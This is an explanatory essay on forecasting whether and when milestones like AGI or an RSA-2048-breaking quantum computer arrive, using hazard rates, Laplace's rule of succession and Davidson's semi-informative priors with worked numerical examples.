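# Forecasting one technology milestone with a model of time: hazard rates, how their parameters are justified, and how much each changes the answer

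## How a hazard rate becomes a probability by a date

Technology forecasters estimate whether a technology will come to exist, and when. They often estimate the probability of one event by one date, such as the probability that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, or a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 by then. RSA-2048 is an encryption scheme that stays safe only as long as nobody can factor a certain kind of 617-digit number. A forecaster can judge the probability directly or model time. To model time, the forecaster gives the event a chance of arriving in each short interval, raises or lowers that chance for particular reasons, and combines the chances up to the date.

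The mathematics is much older than either technology. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who had to set profitable premiums. Statisticians call the field survival analysis and use it for any wait that ends in an event. Rodríguez's *Survival Models* lists age at marriage, the time between births and time spent in a job as examples. The terms come from life tables, so here to "survive" until 2043 means only that the technology has not arrived by then.

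### What "by 2043" leaves open

The *milestone* is the single technological event being forecast, and it must be defined precisely enough that people can later agree whether it has happened. Reliability engineers must likewise define what counts as a failure, which NIST leaves to them and the customer. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a forecast of AGI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A system that matched human workers at ten times their wages would not count as AGI under this definition, though it might under another. For the quantum computer, the definition has to include a time limit, because breaking a key in an hour is a different milestone from breaking one in a year.

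The *deadline* is the date by which the milestone must have happened for the forecast to come true. "By 2043" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, which changes the probability slightly. The forecast also needs a start date. Suppose the chance of arrival is 3% a year. Counted from the end of 2020, the probability of arrival by the end of 2043 is about 50%. Counted from the end of 2026, with no arrival in between, it is about 40%. Two people may therefore give different probabilities only because they made their forecasts at different times.

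### Multiplying yearly chances

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the milestone arrives at a given moment, given that it has not arrived yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading because it applies at one instant and may change at the next.

If a milestone has a 3% chance of arriving in each year, the probability that it does not arrive in the first year is 0.97. Over the first two years, that probability is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94.1%. The window from the end of 2026 to the start of 2043 is 16 years, so the probability of no arrival in the window is 0.97 to the sixteenth power, or about 61.4%, and the probability of arrival is about 38.6%.

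Simple addition gives 16 × 3% = 48%, which is about ten points too high because it counts the full 3% for every year, even though the milestone may already have arrived. There is a 63% chance that it has not arrived before the last year, so that year adds 63% × 3% = 1.9 points to the total, not 3. The figure of 0.48 would be the average number of arrivals in 16 years if the event could happen repeatedly, as a flood can, but a first AGI can arrive only once. Over 34 years, simple addition would give 102%, which is impossible for a probability.

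The yearly chances need not be equal. In one of Davidson's calculations, which starts from the end of 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 in 2021, 1/67 in 2022, and so on down to 1/81 in 2036. The chances fall because each year without AGI counts as evidence that it is hard to build. The probability of no AGI through 2036 is then 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. Davidson uses this calculation to show a method he thinks gives too high an answer, but the multiplication is correct.

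Logarithms turn the product of yearly survival chances into a sum, which is easier to handle. *Survival analysis*, a set of Stanford University course notes, gives the exact rule for chances that come in steps. The survival probability is exp(−H), where H is the sum of −ln(1 − chance) over the steps. Summing the plain chances instead gives the wrong survival probability. At a yearly chance of 3%, each year adds 0.0305 to H, so H is 0.487 after sixteen years, and the probability of the milestone arriving by then is 1 − exp(−0.487), which is again 38.6%.

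### The same result in continuous time

The calculation doesn't have to use steps of a year. Dividing the 3% annual chance into twelve monthly chances of 0.25% lowers the probability over 16 years from 38.6% to 38.2%. Daily steps give 38.1%, and even shorter steps leave that rounded figure unchanged.

To get the limit directly, write S(t) for the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t, and h(t) for the hazard rate. During a very short interval dt, S loses the share h(t) dt of whatever is left:

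dS = −h(t) S(t) dt

Dividing both sides by S(t) dt gives the form Rodríguez works from, in which the hazard rate is minus the slope of ln S:

h(t) = −d/dt ln S(t)

Now add up both sides from the start date, when S = 1 and ln S = 0, to a deadline T years later. The left side becomes the *cumulative hazard*, written H, which is the hazard rate integrated over the window. The right side becomes −ln S(T). So S(T) = exp(−H), and the probability P that the milestone arrives by the deadline is

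P = 1 − exp(−H)

With a constant hazard rate, H is the rate times the number of years. For 3% a year over 16 years, H = 0.03 × 16 = 0.48, exp(−0.48) is 0.619, and P is 1 − 0.619, or 38%.

When H is small, it is close to the probability P, which is probably why people can add yearly chances without much error. At 0.1% a year for 16 years, H is 1.6% and P is almost the same. The gap widens as H grows. P is 63% when H is 1, 86% when H is 2, and 95% when H is 3.

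The probability of reaching the milestone by a deadline depends only on the total hazard accumulated by then. A hazard rate of 6% a year for eight years followed by zero for eight years gives the same 38% as a steady 3% for all sixteen, although the two patterns give different probabilities for every earlier date. A changing rate is therefore not much harder to handle. *Exponential*, the NIST handbook's page on the constant-hazard model, recommends approximating any hazard curve with short periods of constant rate. The forecaster then multiplies each rate by the length of its period and adds the results to get the total.

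### A yearly probability is not quite a rate

The worked case gave two answers because "3% a year" has two meanings. It gives 38.6% if it is the probability of arrival within a year and 38.1% if it is the instantaneous rate. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017), a NASA note, shows the same ambiguity for land in a 100-year floodplain. The chance of at least one flood in ten years is 9.5% if the classification means a rate of one flood per hundred years, and 9.6% if it means a 1% probability each year.

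Confusing an annual probability with a hazard rate matters little when the difference is a tenth of a percentage point, but the error is larger at higher values. A 30% probability in each of three years gives 66%, while a rate of 0.30 a year gives 59%. A rate, unlike a probability, can also exceed 1. A rate of 2 a year means an 86% chance within the year.

### From a stated probability back to a rate

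Many forecasts come as a bare probability by a date, and the formula runs backwards:

H = −ln(1 − P), and with a constant hazard rate, h = −ln(1 − P) / T

Medical modellers routinely make this conversion. For example, *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the protocol for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, uses both formulas to turn published relapse and survival rates into probabilities for its model. Over a 16-year window, the conversion gives the following figures.

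| Probability within 16 years | Cumulative hazard H | Constant hazard rate per year | Median wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.3% | 216 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.7% | 105 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 50 |
| 38% | 0.48 | 3.0% | 23 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 4.3% | 16 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 10.1% | 7 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 18.7% | 4 |

The last column gives the time by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Setting exp(−hT) equal to one half and solving for T gives ln 2 / h, or roughly 0.69 divided by the rate. At 3% a year, that is 23 years. The mean wait, 1/h, is longer, at 33 years, because the small chance of a very late arrival raises the average.

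Under a constant hazard, the median remaining wait, or half-life, is the same from any starting point. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes this property when applying the model to AI systems that fail partway through long tasks. For a milestone, a forecaster who holds to 3% a year has a median wait of 23 years in 2026, and the median is still 23 years in 2036 if nothing has happened by then. The expected date moves back one year for every year of waiting. No other distribution behaves this way, and Rodríguez doubts that the constant-hazard model is realistic enough by itself for most applications. It works better as a way to put forecasts with different deadlines on one scale.

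A constant hazard also makes arrival certain eventually, because the cumulative hazard H grows without limit, but some technologies may never arrive. Rodríguez treats the parallel case of marriage. Some people stay single for life, so the average age at marriage for the whole population is undefined, but the share who have married by 40 is well defined. The probability that a technology arrives by a deadline is well defined for the same reason. A median wait depends on whether it is conditional on arrival. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of never arriving and otherwise follows the 3% hazard. The median wait is 23 years if we assume the milestone arrives, and 33 years if we don't. Published forecasts do not always make clear which median they report.

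### Forecasts that have aged

The forecast of 38% by the start of 2043 was made at the end of 2026. If the milestone has not arrived six years later, what should the same forecaster believe, using the same hazard rate?

The original 38.1% included 16.5 points for arrival in the first six years. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2032, those points come out of both the 38.1 and the total of 100, so the probability is now 21.6 / 83.5, or 26%. The hazard formula gives the same answer more directly. Ten years remain, so H = 0.30 and P is 26%.

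The probability can therefore fall from 38% to 26% while the hazard rate stays at 3%. A forecaster who still reported 38% at the end of 2032 would have implicitly raised the rate to nearly 5%. For this reason, Davidson plots his AGI probabilities twice, once as of 1956, when research began, and once after taking account of 64 years without AGI. The second set of curves drops the years that have passed and also reflects a lower hazard rate, because he treats the rate as unknown and reduces his estimate of it in light of the failures.

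### Whose probabilities these are

In a NIST example, about 30% of fuel pumps fail within five years of typical use. That figure is both the share of all such pumps that fail, which the manufacturer could check by counting, and the probability that a given pump fails. For a technological milestone, the figure can only be a probability. The first AGI can arrive only once, so nobody can count the share of cases in which it arrived by 2043.

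The probabilities in these models are degrees of belief. A hazard rate of 3% reflects the forecaster's information, and two careful people can hold different rates. Open Philanthropy describes the output of Davidson's full report as what "it would be reasonable to believe" before looking at evidence such as how far AI research has come. Davidson warns that his numbers rest on highly subjective judgement calls and that other authors would have reached different numbers.

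Suppose a forecaster finds constant hazard rates of 1% and 5% a year equally plausible. Over 16 years, they give probabilities of 15% and 55%, which average to 35%. Averaging the rates first, to 3%, gives 38%. The correct answer is 35%, because in this example the rate is either 1% or 5%, not 3%. As Ord notes, a mixture of constant hazards behaves like a single hazard that declines over time.

### Reasons, and the single-number alternative

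Most arguments about a milestone enter such a model as changes to the hazard. An *inciting consideration* is a reason to expect earlier arrival, such as more funding or a useful new tool. A *blocking consideration* is a reason to expect later arrival or none, such as a ban, a shortage or a physical limit. An inciting consideration that doubles the 3% hazard for the whole window raises the probability from 38% to 62%, while a blocking consideration that halves it lowers the probability to 21%. A ban that halves the hazard only from the start of 2037 has a smaller effect, lowering the probability from 38% to 32%.

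A forecaster can judge the probability by the deadline directly, without a hazard rate, and still be right. Converting a judged 38% into 3% a year adds no evidence about whether the milestone will happen by 2043, and a good direct judgement is better than a model with a carelessly chosen hazard rate. But a single probability for 2043 doesn't determine the probabilities for other dates. It leaves open what to believe in 2032 if the milestone hasn't happened, and how much a ban starting in 2037 should change the forecast.

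Converting probabilities back into hazard rates can also reveal a belief the forecaster didn't know they held. Someone at the end of 2026 might say, without much thought, that a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 25% chance by the end of 2060. These moderate-sounding figures imply a hazard of 5.6% a year for four years and then 0.2% a year for the next thirty, a fall by a factor of about 26. The forecaster may have a good reason to expect such a drop, such as a conviction that the current approach will either succeed soon or prove a dead end. If not, at least one of the two probabilities needs to change.

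## Estimating the rate from years without success

A forecaster who uses a hazard rate of 3% a year needs a basis for that number. An insurer can estimate a death rate by dividing deaths by years of life observed. For AGI, the same method divides zero arrivals by the 64 years from 1956, when research began, to the end of 2020. The resulting rate is zero, and a forecaster who used it would be certain that AGI will never arrive.

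Years without success are evidence about the rate because they are more likely under some rates than others. If the yearly chance of AGI had been 10%, the probability of going 64 years without it would have been about 1 in 850. At 1% a year that probability is 53%, at 0.1% it is 94%, and at 0.01% it is 99%. The record is therefore strong evidence against high rates but weak evidence for choosing among low ones. To get a single number, the forecaster needs a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about the rate from before the record began, and most of the disagreement about this method concerns that prior.

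### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a *trial*, an attempt that may succeed or fail, and assumed that every trial had the same unknown chance of success, q. His prior made every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely.

For AGI, each year is a trial and success means that AGI arrives. After n failures, the weight on each value of q is proportional to (1 − q)^n, the probability of n failures in a row at that value. The probability of m more failures is the average of (1 − q)^m under those weights:

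∫(1 − q)^(n+m) dq / ∫(1 − q)^n dq = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, where the integral of (1 − q)^k is 1/(k + 1). With m = 1, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which statisticians call virtual observations.

Davidson's full 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applies the rule to AGI with n = 64. This gives yearly chances of 1/66, 1/67 and so on, which combine to a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

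### What goes wrong in the first year

Before any failures, n is 0 and the rule gives a chance of 1/2. Someone using it at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded AI research, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. They had good reason to expect a longer wait, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but Laplace's prior leaves that knowledge out. Davidson argues that the excess carries over to later dates, so that anyone who corrected the 50% for the first year would also end up with less than 20% for 2036.

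The rule's result also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. Switching from yearly to daily trials puts 365 trials in the first year instead of one, which raises the probability of AGI in that year from 1/2 to 365/366 even though nothing about AI research has changed. The probability rises because assuming that all values of a daily chance are equally likely is far more optimistic than assuming the same about a yearly chance.

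After 64 years without success, the choice of unit hardly changes the forecast. Daily trials give a 20.0% chance of success by 2036, and yearly trials give 19.8%. The choice matters much more when the record is short compared with the unit. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%.

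### A version without trials

Sevilla and Erdil solve the problem of units by no longer dividing time into trials. They assume that arrivals occur at an unknown constant rate, λ, and look for a prior on λ that stays the same whether time is measured in months or years. This leads to a prior proportional to 1/λ, under which a rate between 0.1% and 1% a year is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. The prior's total weight is infinite, so it is not a proper probability distribution, but updating it on data can produce one. After S arrivals in T years, the probability of no arrival in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S).

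For something that has never happened, S is 0 and the formula gives a 100% probability of no arrival, however long the wait. The prior puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and no number of failures can remove it. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which gives

(1 + t/T)^(−1) = T / (T + t)

Applying Laplace's rule to shorter and shorter trials leads to the same formula. For AGI, as of the end of 2020, it gives a probability of 64/80 for no arrival by the end of 2036, so the probability of arrival is again 20%.

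Requiring the answer not to depend on the unit of time doesn't determine how large the virtual success should be. Half a virtual success gives (1 + t/T)^(−1/2), which also doesn't depend on the unit, and it lowers the probability for 2036 from 20% to 11%. The choice of prior matters much less for events that have happened many times. Sevilla and Erdil use the example of large earthquakes in Chile, with 14 on record since 1906. Their rule gives a 55.6% chance of another between mid-2022 and the start of 2030, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60.5%.

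T / (T + t) can also be derived without using a rate. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. If an observer has no reason to think they are looking at a special moment, the share of the total duration that has already passed is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. For the wait for AGI, more than t years remain if that share is below T / (T + t), which has probability T / (T + t). Sevilla and Erdil note that adding a success has the same effect as assuming the observer is equally likely to look at any point in time.

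That assumption is hard to accept near the start of a project. The researchers at Dartmouth knew they were at the beginning, yet a year later the formula would have given them a 50% chance of AGI in the following year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They recommend Davidson's method when background knowledge is available.

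### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps the same trials but changes the prior. The *first-trial probability*, p, is the probability of success the forecaster assigns to the first trial before seeing any failure. Laplace's value is 1/2. Davidson's best guess for a calendar year of AI research is 1/300, with a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, based on how long other ambitious projects took.

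In place of Laplace's flat prior he uses a beta distribution, one of a family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the flat one. If the number of virtual successes is one, a first-trial probability of p corresponds to 1/p − 1 virtual failures, or 299 of them for p = 1/300. After n real failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(1/p + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next m trials, as in Laplace's case, cancels nearly everything and leaves the probability of no success:

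(1/p − 1 + n) / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

The waiting time then has a beta-geometric distribution. Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. For p = 1/300, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, the probability of no AGI is 363/379, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%.

The problem of units also disappears, as long as the forecaster chooses p to match a probability over a fixed period. Someone who assigns a 10% chance to AGI in the first 20 years chooses a much smaller p for monthly trials than for yearly ones, and the two models then agree almost exactly.

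The table below gives the probability of AGI from 2021 to 2036 with one virtual success. The second column gives the probability if failures don't change the yearly chance from its starting value.

| First-trial probability | Constant chance | Failures counted from 1956 | Failures counted from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 15% | 8.9% | 12% |
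| 1/50 | 28% | 12% | 19% |

If a forecaster starts at 1/1000, 64 years of failure lower the answer by only a tenth of a percentage point, because the forecaster expected those failures. If the starting value is 1/50, they cut the answer by more than half. Davidson concludes that the long wait for AGI is a good reason to doubt a very high probability, but a weak reason to hold a very low one. A forecaster who gives 1% for 2036 in this model must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

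The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the final answer. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of Davidson's report, gives his first-trial probability as 4%, which is his result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced a result of 15% for 2036.

### How much each failure counts

The number of *virtual successes*, v, sets how fast failures lower the estimated chance per trial. In general, the chance after n failures is

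1 / (1/p + n/v)

so half a virtual success makes each failure count double. A large v suits a forecaster who already knows roughly how hard the task is, perhaps because many similar projects took similar amounts of time. A small v suits one who thinks the task is either very easy or very hard, since a few failures then point strongly towards very hard. As v grows without limit, failures stop mattering and the model turns into one with a constant chance.

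Davidson chooses v by asking which updates look sensible. The table's second and third columns start from a first-trial probability of 1/100. The last two columns give the probability of AGI from 2021 to 2036, counting failures from 1956.

| Virtual successes | Yearly chance after 50 failures | Yearly chance after 100 failures | AGI by 2036, starting at 1/100 | AGI by 2036, starting at 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
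| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% |

If the yearly chance is 1/100, the probability of fifty failures in a row is about 60%, so Davidson thinks cutting the estimate to 1/600 after them would be an overreaction. The probability of a hundred failures is only 37%, so a cut to 1/110 seems too small to him. He prefers to set the number of virtual successes between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1 because it makes the arithmetic easy to interpret. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of success within 299 years. Sevilla and Erdil find this choice less well motivated than the rest of his method and would like a more rigorous treatment. Within his preferred range, though, the choice changes the answer by less than a percentage point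 when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

### When to start counting

The *start time* is the date from which the forecaster counts failures. It should mark when success became a serious possibility, so that earlier failures are weak evidence about later chances. Besides 1956, Davidson considers 1945, the date he gives for the first digital computer, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Moving the start time from 1956 to 2000 reduces the number of failures from 64 to 20. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this raises the probability of success by 2036 from 9% to 12%.

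The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. With one trial per year, the probability by 2036 then falls to about 0.2% for any first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/50. Davidson rejects this result because it gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year of modern research. When he weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then gives about 3% by 2036, compared with 4.2% when the count starts in 1956.

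With one virtual success, real and virtual failures have the same effect, so a lower first-trial probability can offset a later start time. A forecaster who starts in 1956 at 1/300 and one who starts in 2000 at 1/344 will agree about every year after 2000. Two people who disagree about when AI research began may therefore make the same forecast. If they use the same first-trial probability, their forecasts will differ, and the higher that probability is, the more they will differ.

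### The same forecast from the end of 2026

Suppose no AGI has arrived by the end of 2026. In the 1/300 case, n is then 70 and ten years remain, so the probability of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 369/379. The probability of AGI by that date falls from 4.2% to 2.6%.

Nearly all of this drop comes from the window being six years shorter, as all of it would under a constant hazard. Six more years without success lowered the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370. Starting the ten remaining years at 1/364 instead would still give just 2.7%. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the yearly chance would have fallen more, from 1/66 to 1/72, but the shorter window would still account for most of the drop.

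The 2.6%, like the rest of Davidson's figures, does not account for how far AI research has come, so anyone forecasting for 2036 has to add that evidence separately.

### A falling estimate of a constant rate

In Davidson's model the true chance per trial never changes, but the estimate falls with each year of failure because the forecaster becomes more confident that the task is one of the harder ones. A forecaster who finds yearly chances of 1% and 5% equally plausible starts with an average of 3%. A run of 64 failures has a probability of 53% if the yearly chance is 1% and 4% if it is 5%, so the weights shift from 50–50 to about 93–7, and the average falls to 1.3%.

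For this reason, a falling hazard in such a model is not a prediction that research will slow down or run out of ideas. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that different processes can produce the same curve. Zhao studies AI systems that fail partway through tasks, where success rates drop with task length in a way that suggests a falling hazard. For a family of curves that includes 1 / (1 + t/T), the formula Sevilla and Erdil use, the same curve can come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the rate differs from task to task. It can also come from hazards that rise during each task, given a suitable spread of difficulty. Zhao's method for telling these cases apart is to run the same task several times, which nobody can do with the first arrival of AGI.

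### Whether research is a series of trials

The model assumes that research had the same chance of producing AGI in 1957 as in 2020. But each year's work builds on earlier results, and no amount of luck would have let anyone build AGI in 1957. A critic can go further and argue that the idea of a "first trial" is meaningless, because no identifiable attempt in 1957 had a 1/300 probability of producing AGI. On this view, the 1/300 figure, which is the most important number in the model, doesn't describe anything real.

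Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic. One of his replies is that if AGI had no chance in the first ten years, a forecaster can start the count in 1966, which raises the estimate in the 1/300 case only from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits this is crude, since the chance would not jump up in a single year. Another reply is to use a model in which AGI needs several steps. This lowers the chance in the early decades but gives similar yearly chances later.

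His main reply, in Appendix 12 of the report, is that the forecaster can forget about trials and judge the resulting distribution directly. The 1/300 case then describes what someone might have believed in 1956 about how long AGI would take: a 14% chance within 50 years, 25% within 100, 50% within 299, and 20% for a wait of more than 1,200 years. The first-trial probability is the probability this distribution gives to the first year. The forecaster can also update on failure without a theory of trials, by dividing the 3.5% probability on 2021–2036 by the 82.4% on everything after 2020, which gives 4.2%, as before.

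This is a good answer to the complaint that a first trial is meaningless. A forecaster can disagree with a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of research, but the claim has a clear meaning. Zhao's result strengthens this answer because a process whose hazard rises as work accumulates could produce the same curve.

Davidson also acknowledges a drawback of the reply, which is that without the trials, his choice of this family of curves is "unmotivated". The curve is highest in the first year, so someone who believed it in 1956 would have thought AGI about one and a half times as likely to arrive in 1957 as in 2021. Few people would choose that shape if they drew the curve by hand.

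Davidson argues that other reasonable shapes would change the probability for 2036 by less than a factor of two, if the forecaster's views about difficulty, failures and future research effort stay the same. This holds in simple cases. Suppose the probability of arrival rises in proportion to the years since 1956, and the total for the first 100 years stays at 25%. The probability of AGI in 2021–2036, given none before, is then 6.4%, about one and a half times his 4.2%. Davidson calls his argument "not water-tight" and lists about a dozen other distributions that he did not examine closely.

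The factor-of-two limit does not hold for a forecaster who has reason to single out particular years. If half of the same 25% probability falls in 2021–2036 and the rest is spread evenly over the other 84 years, the answer is 14%, more than three times Davidson's. He would say that nobody in 1956 could reasonably have singled out those sixteen years, and that seems right for someone who knows only how long researchers have tried and failed. But by 2020 forecasters also had decades of evidence about computing power and the performance of AI systems, and anyone who thinks that evidence makes particular years more likely has no reason to accept the limit.

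## Justifying the starting rate

Years of failure can lower a starting rate, but forecasters need other evidence to choose it. Davidson finds the first-trial probability, his most important input, the hardest to estimate. Forecasters can justify their choice by looking at how long similar projects took, or by working backwards from probabilities that experts and forecasting crowds have stated.

To estimate a rate from past projects, a forecaster chooses a *reference class*, a set of past cases they judge similar enough to the milestone. AGI belongs to many reference classes, which give different rates, so Davidson uses four and weights each by how relevant he thinks it is.

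A class often suggests a probability of success over a long period, not in one year. If that probability is c within N years, and the forecaster uses one virtual success, the matching first-trial probability p is given by

1/p = 1 + N(1 − c)/c

A 25% chance within 100 years, for example, gives 1/p = 301, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300.

### Ambitious technologies

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He calls a technology feasible if a large share of experts think it will be possible eventually and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists examples of what research has achieved. The table counts the DNA example twice because it has two end points, and so matches his total of 11 cases.

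| Case | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, from before the discovery of the electron to the Standard Model | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Nuclear physics, from before knowledge of the strong force to the atom bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| Chemistry, from Lavoisier's definition of an element to the periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| Genetics, to an understanding of how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927–1957 | 30 |
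| Genetics, to rapid DNA sequencing and editing | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| Medicine, from folk remedies to most of today's antibiotic classes | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| Flight, from before the first aeroplane to the Moon landing | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| Computing, from the first digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
| Solar power, from the first panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
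| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| Steam, from the first commercial engine to 80% of US power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

The mean is 78 years and the median is 75. If AGI took about as long, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50.

The last four cases are a poor match for a milestone because they measure how long a technology took to spread. The first solar panel, for example, existed at the start of its 136 years, so a forecaster waiting for one would have had no wait. Dropping those four cases lowers the mean to 61 years but the median only to 69, and the first-trial probability matching that median rises only slightly, from 1/76 to 1/70.

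Most of the cases also fail the condition that a field was explicitly trying to build the thing. No physicist in 1895 was aiming at the Standard Model, and nobody in 1930 was trying to build an atom bomb. Davidson suspects that goals set in advance succeed less often than open-ended exploration, and he counts this as a reason for a lower starting rate. He also thinks AGI may be a more ambitious goal than anything on the list, and that it may arrive as thousands of specialised systems that need several separate breakthroughs.

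The more serious problem is survivorship. Every case on the list is a success, and a field whose researchers worked for a century and got nowhere would not appear. Davidson cuts his estimate by a factor of three for this reason, without counting any failures. If we treat the list as 11 successes in 860 years of work, the rate is one success per 78 years. Dividing that rate by three requires another 1,720 years of work without a success, or about 17 fields in which researchers tried for a century and failed. A historian could investigate how many such fields there were.

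Davidson thinks the bias is less severe for AGI for two reasons. Scientists tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a field that lasts for decades has probably found something promising, and most experts regard AGI as feasible. Both points are sensible, but they use information that nobody had in 1956, when AI research could have turned out to be a passing fad. A forecaster who raises the first-trial probability because the field survived is using part of the record to set a number that is meant to be chosen before seeing the record.

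From this class, Davidson takes a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic estimate of 1/50. The optimistic estimate gives AGI a 50% chance in the first 50 years. He also sets a lower bound of 1/3000, because he thinks it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in a century.

### Developments that transformed work and society

People sometimes object that expecting AGI is unrealistic because it would change the world so much. Davidson quantifies this objection by asking how often such changes happen. He counts two in the last 10,000 years: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

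Two events in 10,000 years give a rate of 1/5000 a year. Davidson instead assumes that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Technology progressed far more in recent centuries than in earlier ones, so the rate for a modern year rises to 1/130, almost 40 times higher. He treats 1/130 as an upper bound, since AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society.

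*The next technological revolution could come this century*, a note by AidanGoth on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the rise of *Homo sapiens* as a third event. Without weighting, that makes three events in roughly 300,000 years, or 1/100,000 a year. This is a twentieth of the earlier rate, because the extra event brings a much longer record with it. Yet the note argues that the next revolution could come this century, and the gaps between the three events have indeed become much shorter.

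The rate from this class therefore depends mostly on how the forecaster weights the years. Davidson finds the class only somewhat informative because very few developments, and possibly none, have had an impact comparable to AGI's.

### Mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how long it takes to resolve notable mathematical conjectures. It did not pick them for their difficulty. An unresolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. Using 1/170 as the first-trial probability gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036, counting from the end of 2020.

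Davidson considers these data better than those for any other class, but he finds the class the least informative because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. One of the report's academic reviewers was more favourable because he thought AGI might well depend on a breakthrough, in which case the conjectures are evidence of how often breakthroughs happen. He added that the rate depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough, which was partly why he had little confidence in any of the numbers.

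### Applying the same rate to other technologies

A forecaster who assigns AGI a certain rate because a scientific field is trying to build it should assign a similar rate to other technologies that scientific fields are trying to build. Davidson uses this to check the rate for consistency. He supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in the next ten years. He concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the limit falls to 1/300.

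Ten technologies over ten years make 100 chances of success, so the expected number of successes is below 0.5 only if each technology's yearly chance is below 1/200. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to that level after about 100 years of failure. Fields with fewer years of failure need a lower first-trial probability. With 64 years, as AGI had in 2020, the limits on it are about 1/136 and 1/336, and Davidson's best guess of 1/300 is slightly above the stricter limit. If the forecaster lists 20 technologies instead of 10, the allowed yearly chance halves.

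Davidson thinks the check is highly relevant in principle, because nobody should trust a method that makes unrealistic predictions elsewhere, but he puts very little weight on the exact figures. He concludes that first-trial probabilities above 1/100 might lead to implausible results, but that he has no good argument against lower ones.

The method also gives every technology in the reference class the same starting rate, which is another limit. A quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 belongs with AGI in the class of ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/300 and counts failures from 1996, when the US government announced its interest in quantum computing. If no one has built such a computer by the end of 2026, the probability of success by the end of 2036 is 2.9%. The same starting rate gives 2.6% for AGI over the same ten years,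 and the difference comes entirely from the start times. Anything that makes one technology easier than the other has to enter the model separately.

Davidson also considers whether his method would give too high a probability to absurd events, such as finding the philosopher's stone. He replies that the inputs would be different, because no serious field is looking for the stone, which lowers the first-trial probability, and because people searched for it for centuries, so the count of failures starts much earlier. There is also good reason to think the stone is impossible. For something like a colony on Mars, which would have obvious precursors, he would forecast the precursors instead.

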